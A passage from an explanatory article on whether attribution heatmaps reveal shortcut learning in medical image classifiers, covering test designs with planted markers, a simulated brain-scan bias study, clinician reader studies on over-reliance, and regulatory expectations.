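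| Networks | Test films | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | Marked | 2.1 |
| Balanced | Marked | 2.0 |
| Balanced | Unmarked | 1.0 |

The learned-cue effect is 0.1 and the visibility effect is 1.0. Maps from networks that ignore the marker look almost the same as maps from the tied networks, which show twice the average importance on the marker. A developer who saw only the tied networks' maps might wrongly conclude that the method had exposed the shortcut.

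Suppose the scores also vary between networks with a standard deviation of 0.15. A rule that called every network above 2.05 a shortcut learner would then be right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The map shows very well whether a marker is present, but the marker is already visible on the film. Scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 1.0 would be much more useful because the learned-cue effect would be 1.8 and the visibility effect only 0.2.

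The learned-cue effect uses only marked films because a missing marker is evidence of health in the tied data. A faithful map may therefore highlight the empty corner of an unmarked film, and subtracting the tied networks' scores on unmarked films would penalise a good method. The networks trained without markers show how much importance the maps assign to an unfamiliar object.

*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for a challenge at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, shows what happens without the balanced networks. It trains a small pneumonia classifier on children's chest films with a bright square in one corner for pneumonia and in the opposite corner for health. Accuracy is 1.000 with the squares and 0.671 without them, when calling every film pneumonia would score about 0.63. On one marked film, the square covers 1.6% of the image and receives these shares of the importance:

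| Method | Share on the marker |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% |
| Gradient | 26% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

Grad-CAM clearly missed a cue that the network used, at least on this film. The other methods marked the cue, but they might also mark a bright square that a network had learned to ignore. The notebook compares the methods on only one network and one film, and its shortcut predicts the label perfectly, which makes the cue easier to learn than most real ones.

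### A precedent in simulated brain scans

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, came closer to the full design. Their tool, SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images), creates simulated patients by deforming a template of an average brain. A deformation of the left insular cortex represents disease, and a second deformation in another region serves as the spurious cue.

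Stanley and colleagues made 2,002 simulated three-dimensional brain scans, about half with the disease. They produced three versions of the dataset with the same simulated patients. In two versions, the cue appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the others, either next to the diseased region or in the opposite half of the brain. The third version had no cue. They trained five networks on each version, with matching seeds across versions, so any difference between versions had to come from the cue.

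The networks' accuracy rose from 84.8% without the cue to 87.7% with the near cue and 86.8% with the far one, but their predictions also came to depend on whether a brain had the cue. With the near cue, they detected 94% of diseased brains that had it and 74% of those that didn't, and gave false positives for 27% of healthy brains with it and 8% of those without. Compared with the small gaps that existed without any cue, the near cue widened the gap in detection by 22 percentage points and the gap in false positives by 20. The far cue widened them by 17 and 12 points.

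Stanley and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut. Reweighing gives each training scan a weight that makes the cue and the disease statistically independent:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{cue group})\,P(\text{diagnosis})}{P(\text{cue group and diagnosis})}$$

With equal numbers of diseased and healthy brains, a diseased brain with the cue gets a weight of about 0.71 and a healthy brain with the cue gets 1.67. This weighting removed nearly all of the extra gaps. Another method, unlearning, trained the networks until their internal features predicted the cue no better than chance. Yet with the near cue, gaps of 12 and 16 points remained. This is a good reason to check a network's predictions directly instead of relying on its internal features.

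SmoothGrad maps of the original networks highlighted both the diseased region and the cue. The cue's region was more important than in networks trained without the cue. Because the scans differed too, that increase could come from learning to use the cue or from the cue being visible in the scan. The reweighed networks help to separate these effects, since they trained on scans with the cue but had no reason to use it. In their maps, the region was about as important as in maps of networks that had never seen the cue. The increase in this experiment therefore apparently came mostly from learning to use the cue.

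This is a better result than other methods gave in the watermark experiment, which may be because a slightly deformed region stands out much less than a white logo. The maps were also averages over ten correctly classified scans, and an average can look clearer than any single patient's map. Stanley and colleagues tested one network design and say that their results are unlikely to generalise directly to models trained on real data. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) adds that SimBA covers only local deformations and simulated changes in intensity, while real scans can contain many interacting confounders.

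### Harder versions of the test

A method that handles one bright marker may fail on other images. The developer can repeat the experiment with one property changed at a time:

- **Correlated noise.** Add white noise to one set of films and smoothed noise of equal variance to another. Put the same noise in a strip outside the lungs, where a network could use it as a suppressor. Replacing the strip with fresh noise shows whether the output depends on it. If it does, a highlight there is faithful even though it violates the statistical association property.
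- **Dark and bright lesions.** Plant lesions with equal contrast, some darker and some brighter than the lung, and use both a black and a white marker. Repeat the maps with a constant offset that the network cancels, as Kindermans and colleagues did.
- **Local and diffuse signals.** Compare a small lesion with a faint haze over both lungs. In independent noise, detectability depends on the signal's strength per pixel times the square root of its area, so a haze over 10,000 pixels should be a tenth as strong as a lesion of 100. In correlated noise that rule fails, and the developer should adjust the strengths until the networks are equally accurate.
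- **Invisible cues.** Tie pneumonia to a fine noise texture, like the one that separated the CT archives. It has no outline to score, so the measure has to be whether readers who don't know the cue can tell maps of tied networks from maps of balanced ones.

Scores from different versions are not directly comparable. A signal that covers 1% of the film can have a relative importance of up to 100, while one that covers half can't exceed 2. Each version therefore needs its own balanced networks.

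Much of this design already exists in published work, but the combination is new and nobody has yet shown that it works on chest films:

| Part of the design | Published precedent | New and untested |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the starting films | Mahmood and colleagues | Using the check before planting a cue |
| Three regimes, each test image with and without the mark | Clark and colleagues, on photographs | Applying them to a film marker |
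| Matching patients and seeds | Stanley and colleagues | Adding a separate balanced dataset |
| Confirming reliance from predictions | Adebayo and colleagues | The log-odds thresholds |
| Relative importance of the marker | Clark and colleagues | The two effects as a test of the method |
| Correlated noise | Clark and colleagues, on synthetic images | Combining it with a marker and a known suppressor strip |
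| Pass criteria | None for the whole design | All of the thresholds |

### What would count as a pass

The developer should fix the criteria before looking at any maps. A reasonable set would be:

1. The prediction check confirms that the tied networks use the marker and the balanced ones do not.
2. The 95% interval for the learned-cue effect lies above zero, and the effect is larger than the visibility effect.
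3. A threshold chosen on one group of networks detects at least 90% of new tied networks and gives false alarms for at most 10% of new balanced ones.

These limits apply to every version with a visible marker. For invisible cues, the same limits on detection and false alarms apply to the readers' answers instead of the map score.

The interval has to reflect the variation between networks, because testing one network on a thousand films still gives evidence about only that network. With ten networks per regime and a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for the hypothetical effect of 0.1 runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so that method fails the second criterion in two ways. An edge filter is a good check on the code because it uses no network, so its learned-cue effect must be exactly zero.

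The third criterion requires training many networks. To show with 95% confidence that the method detects at least 90% of tied networks, it would have to detect all of 29 new ones. The test would also need a similar number of balanced networks. Lowering the standard from 90% to 80% would reduce the 29 to 14. Many developers could train that many small classifiers, but not that many large ones.

A passing result applies only to the attribution method on networks, films and markers like those in the test. The test doesn't cover cues that overlap the disease, such as a chest tube, or cues that change the whole film, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. It also doesn't cover several weak cues acting together, or whether a radiologist would notice the highlight.

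A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it under three regimes, but it can add its own film markers to images, remove them, and see whether the diagnoses change. This would show whether the classifier depends on those markers, but not whether its attribution maps would reveal reliance on a different cue.

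## What happens when clinicians rely on these maps?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues examined two questions that a confound test cannot answer: whether a clinician would notice a highlight in the wrong place, and whether noticing it would change the diagnosis. In their randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023, they gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For every case, the clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes.

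According to The Hospitalist, each clinician first judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see a heatmap over the chest film explaining each prediction, while 231 saw the predictions without explanations.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians saw some predictions from reasonably accurate models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. The accurate models raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

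In their trial registration, which Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis* reproduces, the researchers predicted that image explanations would partly restore accuracy, but the explanations helped less than they had hoped. The maps correctly marked irrelevant features that the model was using, such as the low bone density of older patients. But a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction. Probably few of these clinicians read chest films for a living, and a radiologist might have found a highlighted bone more suspicious.

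### When the advice is wrong

An experiment published in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest films with advice from a simulated AI system, which was correct for six films and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. The table shows how often they reached the right diagnosis:

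| Advice | With a box on the film | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct. They made no significant difference when it was wrong, but the experiment included only 429 judgements of wrong advice, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 12 points.

Physicians also agreed faster with both correct and incorrect advice when it came with a box. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. On an X-ray showing a dislocated joint at the collarbone, all 75 physicians who saw a box with the correct advice diagnosed it correctly, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw a box with the wrong advice. Yet physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, and the boxes did not make them more confident in their diagnoses, so a hospital that only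 asked its staff about the boxes would have missed the effect.

When three-quarters of the advice was correct, as in this experiment, physicians were still more accurate overall with boxes (about 75%) than with example images (about 70%). But every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a box is better than a diagnosis alone. Three radiologists made the boxes by hand, so the boxes were probably much neater than a typical attribution map.

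Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used real Grad-CAM maps, from a network that did badly on clinical images. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each person received three examinations from a pool of 21, of which the network had classified 12 correctly. Participants judged each image alone and then with its heatmap. After they had seen all the images in an examination, they also learned the network's diagnosis. These are their average accuracies:

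| Examinations | No AI | With heatmap | With the network's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Network wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmaps did not help even when the network was right. When an abnormality was present, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmap. (For these examinations, the paper's text gives 65.9%, 57.6% and 72.4%, which average the student and radiographer results with equal weight.) Students said a heatmap had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

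The later rise in accuracy may not be due to the network's diagnosis alone, because by then participants had seen every view of the limb. Viewing conditions were also poor, which may help explain why accuracy without AI was close to chance. Forty participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic display.

### Does the heatmap add anything to the prediction?

Many studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both a prediction and a map, so they cannot show what the map contributed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, it counts 23 as positive. In one of those 23, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction,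 and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant, so the study is good evidence that the prediction helped, but not that the map did.

The review found only one real-time trial in clinical practice. In that trial, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate.

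The best result for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest films. Those who saw AI predictions with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw the predictions alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on films with lesions and on films without them. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps must have helped by reducing false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free films with heatmaps and about 68% without them.

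In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 CT images and read about 25% faster when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they had already read the same images once without the maps, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the images.

Few studies have tested whether explanations make clinicians safer when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found six that did so explicitly. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of the images it had been set up to misclassify. Both studies that reported a benefit used explanations designed to discourage automatic agreement, one by adding friction and the other by presenting contrasting arguments. Most studies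 in the review were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

Measuring over-reliance also requires trustworthy labels. If the reference diagnosis is wrong and the AI is right, a clinician who agrees with the AI counts as over-reliant. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance at 15.6% using the original labels for 50 images. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images lowered it to 11.4%, and new labels from independent radiologists lowered it to 7.8%. Some of the over-reliance reported in other studies may therefore be due to errors in their labels.

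### What clinicians think of the maps

Clinicians often say that explanations increase their trust, which is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Ud Din and colleagues found increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, found it in four of seven imaging studies.

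In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed a model for diagnosing a muscle disease and complained that its maps had "very broad and generic" highlights. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to compare attribution maps with other displays. The surgeons looked at a still image from pituitary surgery on which software had outlined the anatomy. They rated five additions to the outlines on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5:

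| Display | What it shows | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the model is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | How sure the model is about each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the image resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | The regions that the model considered most important | 3.62 |

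The surgeons rated both certainty displays significantly higher than the saliency map, and did not rank the saliency map significantly above the plain outlines. One complaint was that the saliency map marked the most obvious boundaries rather than the uncertain areas between structures, where surgery is most dangerous. Other surgeons wanted to know how confident the model was, which the map didn't show.

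These ratings apply to the idea of each display and don't measure its performance, because Khan and colleagues drew the maps in image-editing software with invented but plausible values. They also used only one surgical image. A real certainty map could show high certainty for a wrong answer. The task was to identify anatomy rather than diagnose disease, though a radiologist deciding whether to accept a diagnosis might well want the same information.

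### Why a plausible map reassures

A highlight on a lesion can feel like agreement from a second reader. Jaheen notes that people read such a map on a mammogram as evidence that the malignancy score rests on the cancer. How much evidence it provides depends on how often the map would mark the lesion anyway:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{map marks the lesion} \mid \text{network relies on it})}{P(\text{map marks the lesion} \mid \text{network does not})}$$

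Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 70% chance that the network relies on the lesion. If the map marks the lesion 90% of the time when the network relies on it and 10% of the time when it doesn't, seeing the highlight raises the probability to 95%. If the map instead marks the lesion 80% of the time when the network doesn't rely on it, perhaps because the lesion is bright, the probability rises only to 72%, even though the highlight looks the same. The results for the heart ultrasound videos resembled the second case, since the transformer's maps overlapped the ventricle almost as much when its estimate barely depended on that region as when it depended on it more.

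Even if the network relies on the lesion, its diagnosis may be wrong. For example, it may classify a harmless lump as cancer. A radiologist who sees the lump and the highlight on it may take the match as support for the diagnosis, although it only supports the location.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* provides some direct evidence that clinicians are reassured when an explanation agrees with their own reading. In interviews, radiologists discussed explanations of an AI system for cancer staging. One type let them check individual lesions, and it increased their confidence when it matched what they had seen. It helped them find the system's errors on particular lesions, but not faults in how the system combined its findings into a stage.

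*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured clinicians' trust in an AI that explained its diagnoses by listing visible characteristics of the skin lesion. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose with the overlap between their reasons, but the correlation was only 0.087, so overlap explained very little of the variation in trust. Nobody has measured this correlation for heatmaps that highlight a lesion the network ignored.

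### Do maps belong at the bedside?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanations give false reassurance about individual patients. A heatmap marks a region of the image, but clinicians have to guess what the network found there, and they naturally assume it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi et al. consider thorough validation of the model a better basis for trust. Their objection concerns decisions about individual patients, so developers could still use maps to audit a model.

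Defenders of these maps reply that clinicians need some way to question a model's output. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, say that explanations let physicians check predictions against medical knowledge and detect when a model relies on artefacts or one institution's habits. They add that physicians cannot justify or contest a recommendation they do not understand.

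The disagreement is partly about whether clinicians can check maps for reliance on artefacts during ordinary work. The COVID-19 investigators detected such reliance, but they examined many maps, knew how the data had been collected and could edit the images to test their suspicions. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had one map per prediction and a diagnosis to make. Their results support Ghassemi and colleagues' position on individual patients, but do not weaken the case for using maps in audits.

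Some developers have given clinicians rules for using maps to spot unreliable predictions. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advises radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focuses beyond the tumour's edge or is mostly blue, based on differences between maps of correct and incorrect predictions. The rule is reasonable, but on chest films, knowing how concentrated a map was barely improved error detection beyond using the network's own confidence. Such rules need to be tested on new patients and compared with using confidence alone.

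Each use of a map makes a different claim and needs its own evidence:

| Use | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a finding | More hits than chance or a map of typical locations, and better readings than with the prediction alone | Fewer false alarms in one chest film study; no significant gain for neurosurgeons |
| Auditing a model | Different maps for networks that use a cue and networks that ignore it, then edited images to confirm | Good for visible cues that investigators could recognise and edit |
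| Prompting a second look | More corrected mistakes than new ones, counted separately for right and wrong AI outputs | Heatmaps lowered accuracy when an abnormality was present on limb X-rays |
| Reassurance about one patient | Readers accept more correct outputs without accepting more wrong ones | No recovery from biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues |

Omarov (2026) observes in *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* that brain imaging researchers often explain a model only by displaying a saliency map, without testing whether the map is stable, faithful or clinically useful.

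### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software in health care, and its guidance calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan. Borra and colleagues cite the FDA's action plan for medical software and the EU's data protection law, both of which emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight.

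The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is phasing in requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Neither article requires attribution maps or sets a test that a map must pass.

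General demands for transparency do not require a heatmap. A hospital may learn more from clear documentation of a model's training data, intended patients and error rates. Developers who do add a heatmap should still test it, because a misleading explanation does not help clinicians review anything.

### What this means for developers, hospitals and clinicians

A developer should decide what the map is for before choosing a method. For locating disease, a network trained on experts' outlines may do better than an attribution map. If the map is meant to help clinicians catch errors, the developer needs a reader study that compares the prediction alone with the prediction plus the map, and includes enough wrong predictions. Detecting an improvement in clinicians' accuracy on wrong predictions from 25% to 35% takes about 330 judgements of wrong predictions per group. If each clinician sees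 ten wrong predictions, each group needs at least 33 clinicians, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Some of the wrong predictions should come from a known shortcut, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The developer should also test a display of the model's confidence, after checking that the confidence scores match the model's accuracy.

A hospital should ask the supplier for these results and consider satisfaction surveys separately. It should also test the classifier on its own patients and film markers. If it displays maps, it could hide them until the clinician has recorded a first impression. The hospital would then have a record of how often clinicians changed their minds and whether the changes were improvements. Khan and colleagues suggest a similar approach to reduce anchoring on the AI's output, though they did not test it. Trainees need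 particular attention because the student radiographers changed their answers so readily.

A clinician should read the film before looking at the map. A highlight may point to something worth examining again, but a highlight on the lesion shouldn't by itself raise confidence in the diagnosis. A highlight on a tag, a tube or healthy tissue is a reason to distrust the output for that patient until other evidence supports it, and to report the case to whoever maintains the software. The diagnosis may still be correct, since the network may be using that area to correct for noise. A diagnosis can also be wrong when the map has no odd highlights.
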